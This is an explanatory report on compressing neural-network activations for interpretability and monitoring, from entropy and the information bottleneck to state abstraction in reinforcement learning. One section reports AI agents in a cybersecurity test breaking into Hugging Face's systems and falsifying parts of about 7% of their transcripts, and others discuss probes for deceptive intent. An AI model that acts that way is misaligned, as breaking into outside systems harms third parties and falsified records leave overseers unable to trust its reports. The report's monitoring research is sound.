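# Lossy compression of neural activations for interpretability and monitoring

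## What is an activation, and why compress it?

While a neural network runs, it stores its working state as long lists of numbers called activations. Activation compression replaces those lists with something shorter, such as a few labels, a paragraph of English or a single score. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks compute, do this because nobody can read the raw numbers. People who build monitors, which automatically check a model in use and flag problems, do it because they cannot store or inspect everything. Both groups lose some information, and it is hard to know whether they needed it.

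### Layers, token positions and activations

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Each step adds its result, number by number, to the list it received, so the list's length stays the same. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

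An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes at one layer and one token position (a token's place in the text). The word "bank" enters the model as the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". A few layers later, the activations for "bank" differ because attention has added information from the preceding word.

A layer has several parts, so anyone who records activations has to say where in the layer they recorded them. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses the output of the whole layer, after both the attention and feed-forward steps. The recording software in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) can save three vectors per layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the output of the whole layer. For a reply of T tokens, it collects each type of vector in a table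 with T rows and one column for every number in the vector.

A network represents a concept with a combination of numbers in the vector rather than a single number. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide from Astral Codex Ten, gives the toy example of a network with three neurons, and so three numbers in its vector. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread, while no neuron means anything alone. A real network with tens of thousands of neurons can represent millions of concepts this way. So it helps to picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a concept as a direction in that space.

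People want to read these vectors because a model's written output leaves things out. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activation at the line break appeared to encode the rhyme "rabbit". Lindsey (2026) raised a more serious concern in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warning that checks on outputs and written reasoning may get worse as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

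### How much there is to store

Models commonly store each number of an activation in 16 bits, or two bytes. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. One of its activations takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, about 8 KB. Activations for a million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words, take about 8 GB at a single layer.

| What one stores for Qwen3-8B | Per token | Per million tokens |
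| --- | --- | --- |
| The text, as token numbers | 8 bytes | 8 MB |
| Activations at one layer | 8.2 KB | 8.2 GB |
| Activations at all 36 layers | 295 KB | 295 GB |
| Three vectors at each of 36 layers | 885 KB | 885 GB |

The first two rows match the per-token figures for this model in *Cache the Encoder Within* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The text is about a thousand times smaller than one layer's activations.

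Activation data adds up quickly in research projects. The stored files for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer* came to about 3 terabytes, most of it activations and data derived from them, and saving the vectors slowed the models' text generation substantially. Building Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, enough space for about 13 trillion activations of Qwen3-8B's size.

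Activations are harder to interpret than to store. A person reading one number per second would need 68 minutes to read a single activation, and would learn nothing more about the model.

### Bits, rate and distortion

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, supplies the units. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

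A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

Lossless compression lets the user recover the original exactly, as a zip file does. Entropy sets the limit on how short a lossless code can be on average. For example, a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time need at least about 470 bits on average. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, gives up exact recovery to get a shorter code. The rate is the number of bits the code takes. The distortion is the loss from using the code in place of the original, and somebody has to choose how to measure that loss.

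A lossless code for 1,000 flips of a fair coin needs 1,000 bits. If distortion is the share of flips recovered wrongly, and 10% is tolerable, one could store 800 flips and guess the other 200, getting about 100 wrong, at a rate of 800 bits. Shannon's theory shows that for long sequences a better code can reach the same distortion with about 531 bits per 1,000 flips.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and X is a friend's report of it, wrong one time in ten. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) shows that for an error rate q, the mutual information is 1 − h₂(q), where h₂(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For q = 0.1 that gives 0.53 bits. For q = 0.5 it gives zero, because a friend who is wrong half the time tells you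 nothing about the flip.

Now let the friend pass the report to a second person, who also garbles one report in ten. The second report is wrong when exactly one of the two slipped, which happens 18% of the time, and its information about the coin falls to 0.32 bits. The data-processing inequality is the general rule. If a code T depends on Y only through X, a chain that one writes Y → X → T, then

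I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing an observation cannot add information about the thing observed. So if a compressor drops a fact and nobody keeps the original, no later analysis of the code can recover it.

The text and the model's weights (its learned parameters) together determine every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. So anyone who has the model can store just the text and run the model on it again to recover the activations, which amounts to lossless compression by a factor of a thousand. The inequality also means that an activation cannot carry more bits about the user, or anything else, than the text that produced it.

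Activations are useful to examine because they can make information easier to extract, which mutual information does not measure. A long transcript may contain enough evidence for a tireless reader to work out whether the user is a doctor, while an activation may hold the answer in a form that a very simple classifier can detect. Usable information is what a specified class of predictors with limited computing power can extract, and processing can increase it. The data-processing inequality is therefore no argument against translating an activation into English, as long as nobody expects the translation to contain facts that the activation lacked.

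### Compression for speed and memory

Engineers also compress activations to save memory rather than to interpret them. Rerunning a model over a long document for every new question is slow, so they keep a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from each layer's attention step. For Qwen3-8B, the full cache takes 144 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). Liu and colleagues instead store one layer's activations, which take 8 KiB per token, then round each number from 16 bits to 4, reducing the total to 2.25 KiB. *BitSparse* (2026) describes a compact format for the vectors inside certain feed-forward steps. Quantised weights are model parameters rounded in a similar way.

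Only the model uses these codes, and the method does not require them to be interpretable. A 4-bit activation is as hard for a person to interpret as a 16-bit one, so this report does not cover this kind of compression.

It does show clearly how much the measured loss depends on the choice of distortion measure. In one test of 100 examples, Liu and colleagues' 4-bit and 16-bit versions both scored 99, but their outputs were identical on only 34 examples. The rounding did not lower the test score, but it would count as severe distortion for someone who needed to know exactly what the 16-bit system wrote.

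### A reader, a monitor and a record

What counts as a good code depends on who will use it, and the uses pull in different directions.

People read activations to find out what a model was computing, often without knowing beforehand what to look for. The compressed version has to be understandable to a human, and it has to be short because the reader's attention is more limited than storage. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and a researcher can try to label each entry. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one turning an activation into text and the other turning the text back into an activation. Anthropic reports that its NLAs write hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript.

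Monitoring for a fixed target is much easier, at least in principle. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Each check narrows this to one question, such as whether a user is asking for help with a weapon. A yes-or-no answer holds at most 1 bit. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the entropy of the answer is about 0.011 bits per conversation. A single activation occupies 65,536 bits, so the monitor can discard nearly all of it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from an activation. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations while answering, as the research digest *AI Safety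 at the Frontier* (2026) points out. Monitoring with a separate language model of comparable ability could double the compute.

The difficulty is choosing what a probe should detect. AISI's research agenda *Interpretability* lists as an open problem whether researchers can separate a model's representation of an intent to deceive from its representation of whether a statement is true. A probe that picked up the wrong one might do well on its test set and still miss lies.

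The hardest case is keeping a record for questions nobody has asked yet. Lindsey notes that investigations after an incident often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators learn which thoughts matter only afterward. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened, mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's account, which Henry (2026) highlights in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

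That rules out keeping only the text and recomputing the activations from it. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and even someone who had the model could not recompute the right activations from a falsified transcript. Investigators could not examine activations that nobody had saved, though saved activations might not have settled much, since, as Henry concedes, the tools for interpreting an episode of this length and complexity are still at an early stage.

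For a monitor, one can at least specify what the code must preserve. Information theorists call this the relevant variable, Y, and the information bottleneck method finds the shortest code for X that keeps a given amount of information about Y. The method requires specifying Y in advance, which nobody can do for a record of this kind.

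## How is "only the relevant information" defined?

The definition builds on the sufficient statistic, a statistical concept that long predates neural networks. As a running example, suppose the observation X consists of three independent fair bits, a, b and c, and the relevant variable Y is a copy of a that noise flips with probability 0.1. X has an entropy of 3 bits, but b and c are independent of Y, so I(X;Y) = 1 − h₂(0.1) = 0.531 bits, where h₂ is the binary entropy function.

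### Sufficient statistics

A function T = t(X) is a sufficient statistic of X for Y if, once T is known, the rest of X gives no more information about Y. In terms of mutual information, this means I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). For example, if X is a record of 100 coin flips and Y is the coin's unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips doesn't help estimate the bias.

X is always sufficient for Y, so sufficiency alone does not require a shorter code. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, therefore add the standard second condition, minimality. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. In the three-bit example, X and the pair (a, b) are both sufficient, and the minimal sufficient statistic is a alone. Storing a takes 1 bit instead of 3 and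 keeps all 0.531 bits of information about Y. Storing b also takes 1 bit but keeps no information about Y.

When X has finitely many values, replacing each x with p(y|x), the distribution of Y given that observation, gives a minimal sufficient statistic. Observations with the same distribution merge. Here the eight possible values of X collapse into two groups, one where Y = 1 has probability 0.9 and one where it has probability 0.1. If Y is a yes-or-no question, a single number specifies p(y|x). A monitor that could compute the exact probability of harm from an activation could therefore discard the activation without losing any information about that one question.

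The problem with sufficiency is that it is all or nothing. If noise in the example instead flipped Y 10% of the time when b = 0 and 11% of the time when b = 1, the minimal sufficient statistic would have to include b. This would double the rate to 2 bits, though b contributes only about 0.0002 bits of information about Y. In realistic data, almost every detail of X shifts the odds on Y slightly, so a code that must keep everything relevant ends up keeping nearly everything. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, makes the stronger claim that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. For a finite X one always exists, but it may be no shorter than X.

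### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this all-or-nothing condition into a trade-off. They objected that rate-distortion theory requires someone to choose a distortion measure first. Nobody knows which features of a sound wave a listener uses, so an arbitrary distortion measure for speech amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. But there is often a second variable that determines which information is relevant. This is the transcript for speech recognition and the speaker's name for speaker identification, so the same recording needs a different code for each task.

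Given such a variable Y, they look for the code T, possibly with some randomness in it, that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

T may depend on Y only through X. The first term, I(X;T), is the rate, and the second favours codes that keep more relevant information. The number β is the most bits of rate one will accept for one more bit about Y. At β = 0 the best code maps every observation to the same point. As β grows without limit, the code becomes as detailed as the data allow. An equivalent version minimises I(X;T) while keeping I(T;Y) above a chosen floor. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied the same optimisation in 1975, for a different purpose.

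In the three-bit example the best codes have a simple form: store a, but let the stored copy be wrong some fraction q of the time. Zaidi and colleagues give this solution for a single bit, and it carries over because b and c drop out. The formula for the friend's unreliable report then supplies both quantities:

I(X;T) = 1 − h₂(q)

I(T;Y) = 1 − h₂(r), where r = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q

Here r is the chance that the stored bit disagrees with Y. When q = 20%, r is 26%, the rate falls from 1 bit to 0.278 bits, and the relevant information falls from 0.531 bits to about 0.173 bits.

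Corrupting a bit saves no space for a single observation, because the corrupted bit is still a 0 or a 1 and the entropy of the code, H(T), is still 1 bit. Tishby and colleagues measure the rate by I(X;T) instead because it is the number of bits needed per observation when many observations are coded together, as with the 531-bit code for 1,000 coin flips in the previous section. With 20% errors instead of 10%, such a code needs about 278 bits. The random flips describe the code's average behavior.

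| Share of stored a's that are wrong | Rate I(X;T) | Relevant information I(T;Y) | β for which this code is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.56 or less |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.173 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 | 1.81 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.416 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.506 | 2.72 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.531 | the limit as β grows |

The values of β come from a condition that *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) derives for a similar example, in which Y is a noisy record of whether two bits agree. The paper also proves that random flipping beats every other code in that example, and the proof applies to the three-bit case too. The threshold for storing anything is β = 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the noise in Y. For p = 0.1, that is 1.56. Below the threshold, any amount of information stored about a is larger than β times the information it gives about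 Y.

Each additional bit of rate adds less relevant information as the rate grows. The slope of the curve is 1/β, which starts at 0.64 bits of relevant information per bit of rate. Removing the last 1% of errors takes 0.081 bits of rate and adds only 0.025 bits of relevant information.

Another way to save space is to store a exactly for some observations and nothing for the rest. At the same rate of 0.278 bits, one could store a for 27.8% of observations. That keeps 0.278 × 0.531 = 0.148 bits about this Y, less than the 0.173 bits kept by flipping.

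### Solving for the code

The best code has to satisfy three equations at once. In them, D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the distribution q serves as a stand-in for p, which is zero only when the two match:

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β · D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t))) / Z(x,β)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

The top equation assigns an observation x to a codeword t. It favours codewords that are already common and codewords whose odds on Y resemble the odds given x, and a larger β makes it pickier about the resemblance. Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The middle equation works out how common each codeword is, and the bottom one averages the odds on Y over the observations that share a codeword. (The divergence here is in natural-log units, not bits.)

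Each equation depends on the solutions to the others, so Tishby and colleagues start with a guessed code, update the three quantities in turn, and repeat. In the three-bit example with β = 1.66, suppose the initial code copies a exactly. All four observations with the same a have the same odds on Y, so the update encodes them identically, and b and c never enter the code. The code's error rate for a is about 5% after one round, 8% after two, and 11% after three, and it settles near 20% after a few dozen.

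If the iteration instead starts from a code that assigns the two codewords by coin toss, both codewords give even odds on Y. Neither suits any observation better than the other, so the update changes nothing. The code satisfies the three equations but is useless. Tishby and colleagues prove that the iteration converges but note that the proof doesn't imply a unique solution, and Zaidi and colleagues warn that it may stop at an optimum that is only local. For any β above 1.56, the coin-toss code is not even a local optimum, because by Tavakoli and Bose's calculation it is worse than every nearby flipping code. People who run the method therefore have to try several starting points or raise β gradually.

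### A distortion measure that comes from Y

The top equation has the same form as the solution to an ordinary rate-distortion problem, in which the code balances rate against a distortion d(x,t), except that the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) replaces d. Tishby and colleagues stress that they derived this distortion measure after choosing Y, rather than assuming it.

The average distortion equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the relevant information that the code lost. When the code flips *a* 20% of the time, the distortion is 0.116 bits if *a* is stored correctly, because the probability given the code is 74% where the true probability is 90%. If *a* is stored wrongly, the distortion is 1.324 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.116 + 0.2 × 1.324 = 0.358 bits, which matches I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = 0.531 − 0.173.

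The bottleneck's distortion measure depends on p(y|t), which changes whenever the code changes, whereas an ordinary distortion measure stays fixed during the search for a code. The standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, always reaches the best answer when the distortion measure and the set of codewords are fixed. The bottleneck lacks that guarantee because its distortion measure changes during the search.

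### Coding a source seen only indirectly

The same problem had come up decades earlier in communications engineering. In 1962 Dobrushin and Tsybakov considered an encoder that receives only a noisy version of the source. For example, if a microphone records someone speaking in a loud room, the encoder gets the recording X, but the listener wants the speech Y. Engineers call this remote or indirect source coding.

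It reduces to ordinary rate-distortion by a neat trick. The encoder can't compute the true distortion d(y,ŷ) between the source and its reconstruction ŷ, because it never sees y. But it can compute the average distortion given what it does see:

d̃(x,ŷ) = E[d(Y,ŷ) | X = x]

A code has the same expected distortion under d̃ as under d. *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (2025) credits this step to Witsenhausen, and *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) credits it to Berger, who called d̃ the "modified" distortion measure. When d is squared error, it is optimal for the encoder to compute its best estimate of Y from X and then compress that estimate as if it were the source.

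The bottleneck results when the decoder outputs probabilities for the values of Y instead of a single guess, and its loss is log(1/ŷ(y)), the logarithmic loss, where ŷ(y) is the probability it gave to the true value. The average loss is lowest when the decoder outputs p(y|t), and it then equals H(Y|T), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the code is known. The task is then to minimise I(X;T) while keeping H(Y|T) below some level D. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that setting D = H(Y) − α gives the bottleneck problem in which relevant information must be at least α. In the three-bit example, the average loss is 1 bit for a decoder given no information about X, 0.827 bits for one given the 20%-flip code, and 0.469 bits for one given X in full, where the remaining loss comes from the noise in Y.

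This gives the bottleneck a practical meaning that it didn't have at first. Zaidi and colleagues remark that the choice of mutual information in 1999 rested on intuition, and that the coding result came later. The result also shows that the bottleneck does fix a loss function, the logarithmic one. Zaidi and colleagues offer partial reasons to accept this loss. One is a theorem that, under mild conditions, seeing T can improve any decision about Y by at most a constant times the square root of I(T;Y). A code with almost no relevant information is therefore almost useless for every such decision. But a code can hold plenty of information about Y and still miss the part that a particular decision depends on.

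### The Gaussian case

For most distributions the three equations have no neat solution. The main exception is a pair of vectors X and Y that are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their entries follows a bell curve. Chechik and colleagues solved this case in 2005, and the best code turns out to be a noisy linear projection:

T = A·X + noise

To build A, one looks for the direction in X that correlates most strongly with some direction in Y, then the next strongest that is uncorrelated with the one already found, and so on. Statisticians know this as canonical correlation analysis. Call the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and rescale X so that each direction has variance 1. In Tavakoli and Bose's notation, the code multiplies direction i by αᵢ and adds noise of variance 1, where

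αᵢ² = (β·ρᵢ² − 1) / (1 − ρᵢ²) if β > 1/ρᵢ², and 0 otherwise

So each direction has its own threshold, 1/ρᵢ². Once β exceeds it, the code includes that direction, weakly at first and then more strongly as β rises. The same formula gives the threshold in the three-bit example above, where the correlation between a and Y is 0.8 and 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56. Without the noise, the rate would be infinite, because an exact real number takes infinitely many bits.

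Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot a case with four directions, where ρ² is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The entry prices are 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10, and X holds 2.49 bits about Y in all. The formulas give these codes:

| β | Directions in the code | Rate (bits) | Relevant information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.35 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.88 | 2.35 |

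The step from β = 4 to β = 20 more than doubles the rate for another 0.55 bits.

In this solution the directions don't depend on β, which only sets how strongly each one is represented. Outside the Gaussian case, Tavakoli and Bose prove that if some function F(X) is a sufficient statistic, one can compute it once and then compress F(X) instead of X at any β, with no loss. If F(X) is not quite sufficient, the loss at every β stays below a bound that goes to zero as the missing information I(X;Y|F(X)) does. In the three-bit example, one first extracts a and later decides how many errors to allow.

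The Gaussian formulas are the easiest version of the bottleneck to compute, but most monitors have a yes-or-no Y, which can't be Gaussian. The shape of the noise also matters. For their two-bit example, Tavakoli and Bose prove that adding Gaussian noise to the relevant bit is strictly worse than randomly flipping it, at every β high enough for the bit to be worth storing. Gaussian noise leaves the receiver nearly sure of some bits and quite unsure of others. The store-or-leave-blank code has the same problem to a greater degree.

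### Training a bottleneck on data

An activation of 4,096 numbers is not Gaussian or limited to a few possible values, and nobody has a formula for its joint distribution with anything of interest. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi et al., 2016) made the information bottleneck method usable in such cases by replacing both mutual information terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise from samples.

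Their encoder is a network that reads x and outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The code is T = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Because the noise enters from outside, ordinary gradient training can adjust μ and σ. The method also needs a decoder network q(y|t), which guesses Y from the code, and a reference distribution r(t), a fixed Gaussian in their experiments. Then

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)]

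I(X;T) ≤ E[D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t))]

Training minimises the average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) − β·log q(y|t), as written in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023). The objective omits H(Y) because the code can't affect it. Both Alemi and colleagues and Zaidi and colleagues attach β to the rate instead, so a larger β in their papers means more compression. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) again describes the objective as a rate-distortion problem, with a learned classifier's logarithmic loss as the distortion.

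Tavakoli and Bose give the exact error in each bound. The bound on relevant information is too low by the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)), the mismatch between the true probabilities of y given the code and the decoder's probabilities. The bound on the rate is too high by D(p(t)‖r(t)), the mismatch between how often each code value occurs and the reference distribution.

These gaps can be large even when nothing is wrong with the code. In the 20%-flip code, the true probability given the stored bit is 74%. If the decoder is overconfident and returns 90%, the bound gives 0.024 bits of relevant information instead of 0.173. If the reference gives the stored bit a 90% chance of being 1 when the true chance is 50%, the calculated rate is 1.015 bits instead of 0.278.

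Both errors make a code look worse than it is, so a good score on the true distribution is trustworthy, but a bad score may be due to a bad code or a bad decoder. If a network trained to read Y from a compressed activation fails, that alone doesn't show that the information is gone.

*On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that the variational version also assumes, by construction, that X affects Y only through T. Taken literally, this assumption would make every code sufficient. It is harmless as long as one treats the decoder as an approximation and not as a description of how the data arose.

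Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their bottleneck network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck and 1.17% for the best rival technique they list, though they don't present this as a state-of-the-art result. Performance was best when the upper bound on I(X;T) was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The error rate rose sharply once the code held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the amount needed to tell ten digits apart. So the best trained codes either carried several times more information than necessary or carried less than the loose bound suggested, and the experiment doesn't show which.

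Training also tends to break down under strong compression. Tavakoli and Bose compared networks trained end to end, one for each value of β, with a two-stage approach that trains an ordinary classifier once, freezes it, and fits only a small compressor and decoder for each β. Across four image datasets and eight values of β, the two-stage approach averaged 65.6% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for the end-to-end networks. Most of the difference came from the strongest compression settings, where the end-to-end networks collapsed. This suggests that poor results from a variational bottleneck can be due to the training as much as to the limits of the problem.

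### What the definition takes for granted

This definition of relevance depends on the joint distribution p(x,y). Tishby and colleagues take that distribution as given and leave the question of how to get a good enough sample to learning theory. The variational version needs only labelled examples, but any flaws in those examples carry over to its results. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from samples, which has contributed to a long dispute over whether the bottleneck explains deep learning (discussed in a later section).

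An exactly sufficient statistic stays sufficient under some changes in the data. Tavakoli and Bose show that if p(y|x) stays the same and no observation becomes more than k times as common as before, the information missing from a summary grows at most k-fold, so a loss of zero stays zero. The guarantee fails for observations that the original data never contained. Suppose that b was always 0 in the data used to design the three-bit code, and that the noise flips Y one time in ten when b = 0 but nine times in ten when b = 1. The design data give no reason to keep b. If b later becomes a fair coin, the stored a carries no information about Y, while a and b together still carry 0.531 bits.

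The method actively removes information unrelated to Y, because each such bit adds to the rate without preserving anything about Y. The best code for the three-bit example therefore holds zero bits about b. In the speech example, if Y is the transcript, the ideal code discards the voice, so someone who later needs to identify the speaker will have only the words.

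## Can observations be cut down to what a decision needs?

A driver has to watch the road and the other cars but can ignore most of the view through the windscreen, including the clouds. If the relevant variable is a decision, then, the code can be very short. But decisions come in sequences, so a detail that is useless now may matter ten seconds later. The bottleneck in the previous section had one Y for each observation, so it needs extending to cover sequences of decisions.

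### Merging observations with the same future

In a toy version of driving, each observation shows whether a stopped truck in the car's lane is near, far or absent, and whether the sky is clear or cloudy, which changes at random. At every step the car keeps its lane or changes lane, and earns a reward of 1, or 0 if it hits the truck. Keeping lane brings a far truck near, and keeping lane again causes a crash, after which the car restarts on an empty road. Changing lane always leads to an empty road, which stays empty.

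State abstraction groups several observations under the same code. Bisimulation is the standard test of whether this is safe. Under the definition in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020), two observations may share a group if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group.

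The definition is circular because it defines groups in terms of groups, but one can solve it by starting with a coarse grouping and splitting it. In the toy example, "near" separates immediately because keeping lane earns 0 only there. "Far" and "absent" earn identical rewards, but they separate next because keeping lane leads into the "near" group from "far" and not from "absent". The splitting stops there without separating clear skies from cloudy ones, so the six observations reduce to three groups. If all six are equally likely, the code needs 1.58 bits instead of 2.58.

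Now suppose that clouds bring rain, and that lane changes sometimes fail on a wet road. The sky then affects the odds of a later crash, so the same procedure keeps it. Whether the sky is relevant depends on the reward and on how the environment changes, not on what the sky looks like.

Giving every observation its own group also passes the test, just as X is always a sufficient statistic for Y. The useful grouping is the coarsest one that passes. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that this grouping loses nothing in optimal control. They group whole histories of observations and actions, since a single camera frame may not show something that an earlier one did.

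### From exact matches to distances

Exact bisimulation is as brittle as exact sufficiency, because a tiny difference in reward forces a split. Researchers therefore use a distance between observations:

d(s,s′) = max over actions a of [(1 − c)·|R(s,a) − R(s′,a)| + c·W(s,s′,a)]

R is the reward, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next observations into the other. In the toy example with c = 0.5, "near" and "far" are 0.75 apart, "near" and "absent" are 0.5 apart, and "far" and "absent" are 0.25 apart. Two scenes that differ only in the sky are at distance 0.

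Zhang and colleagues prove that if one merges observations within a distance ε, the best achievable total reward in the merged problem differs from the true one by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. The guarantee is very loose. With γ = c = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total is at most 100, and guaranteeing it to within 1 requires an ε of at most 0.00005.

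In practice they train a neural network so that distances between codes match d, estimated for the actions that the agent currently takes. In a driving simulator with a 300-degree camera view, their agent covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent trained directly on the pixels and 107 for a rival method with a learned code. The rival method's crashes were less severe. These averages come from only three training runs. Scenes with different clouds and sun positions ended up with similar codes.

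This method did poorly on harder tests. Freed and colleagues ran it on simulated robots with changing body colours, videos playing behind them and a moving camera. It averaged 68 across six tasks, compared with 277 for DreamerV3, which learns its code by reconstructing the image, and 701 for their own method, VIBES. VIBES is designed to produce the same kind of grouping, so most of the gap must come from how the networks learn. A sound definition of relevance therefore does not guarantee a good code.

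VIBES replaces the distance with a measure of insufficiency. At each step it adds up two quantities:

I(next code; history | code, action) + I(reward; history | code, action)

Both are zero when the full history adds nothing to the code's predictions. To reduce the first, a network that predicts the next code from the current one is trained against an adversary that sees the whole history. Freed and colleagues point out that a code that kept everything would also score zero. The code's fixed length and added noise limit its capacity, which pushes it to discard information.

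An experiment with a robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes tested whether the code dropped the background. Each frame was matched with the five frames from other episodes that had the most similar codes. In the cube-lifting task, 8% of these matches shared the frame's background under VIBES and 41% under DreamerV3, against about 1% for a code that ignored the background. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters, so a network with spare capacity can apparently encode the background and still lift the cube.

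### Learning a code before the reward is known

Bisimulation needs a reward, but engineers often want to learn the code from recorded experience before choosing a task. A popular way to do this is to maximise mutual information between codes and actions at different times. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked whether codes learned this way still allow optimal control.

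The test uses action values, where an action's value is the total future reward from taking it and then acting optimally. A code is sufficient if it merges two observations only when every action has the same value in both, for every reward function considered. An objective passes only if every code that maximises it is sufficient. In the table, Z is the code and A is the action.

| Objective | Quantity maximised | What the code may drop | Sufficient? |
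| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | I(Z at t+1; Z and A at t) | Unpredictable noise | Yes, if reward depends only on the state |
| State-only | I(Z at t+k; Z at t) | Differences that show only once an action is known | No |
| Inverse | I(A at t; Z at t+k, given Z at t) | Anything the agent can't influence | No |

In a plain-language article, Rakelly (2022) uses a traffic light to show how the inverse objective fails. The car can stop or go, and two successive positions show which it did. The colour of the light adds no information about that action, so a code that merges red and green still maximises the objective. Also requiring the code to predict the current reward doesn't help, because the reward is the same under both colours until the car acts.

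Rakelly's example for the state-only objective is a car that reaches a city by turning left and then right, or right and then left. Suppose the four places are home, two junctions and the city, and the recorded driver turns at random. A wrong second turn leads home, and either turn from the city leads back to one of the junctions. Each place then gives 1 bit of information about the next. Merging the two junctions leaves the state-only objective at 1 bit, but the merged code is no longer enough to choose the correct turn. The forward objective falls from 2 bits to 1. In the paper's own counterexamples for both failing objectives, the merged code earned half the optimal return.

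The proof for the forward objective uses the data-processing inequality. A code that maximises the objective, together with the action, holds as much information about the next state as the full observation does. Future rewards depend on the observation only through later states, so a code that lost information about those rewards would also lose information about the next state. The total future reward is therefore as predictable from the code as from the observation, and observations that share a code have equal action values. A footnote gives the exception of a light that shows which of two buttons, chosen at random, pays out. The light predicts nothing about the next state, so the code could drop it.

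The proof also assumes perfect optimisation and data that covers every state, so Rakelly and colleagues tested the objectives on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each code on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on top. The inverse code captured the fruit's position poorly, because the paddle can't move the fruit, and its agent learned more slowly and scored lower. In a version where a gripper has to be open to catch the fruit, the state-only code predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as chance. The forward code worked in both games. The differences between the codes grew when randomly coloured circles were added to the background.

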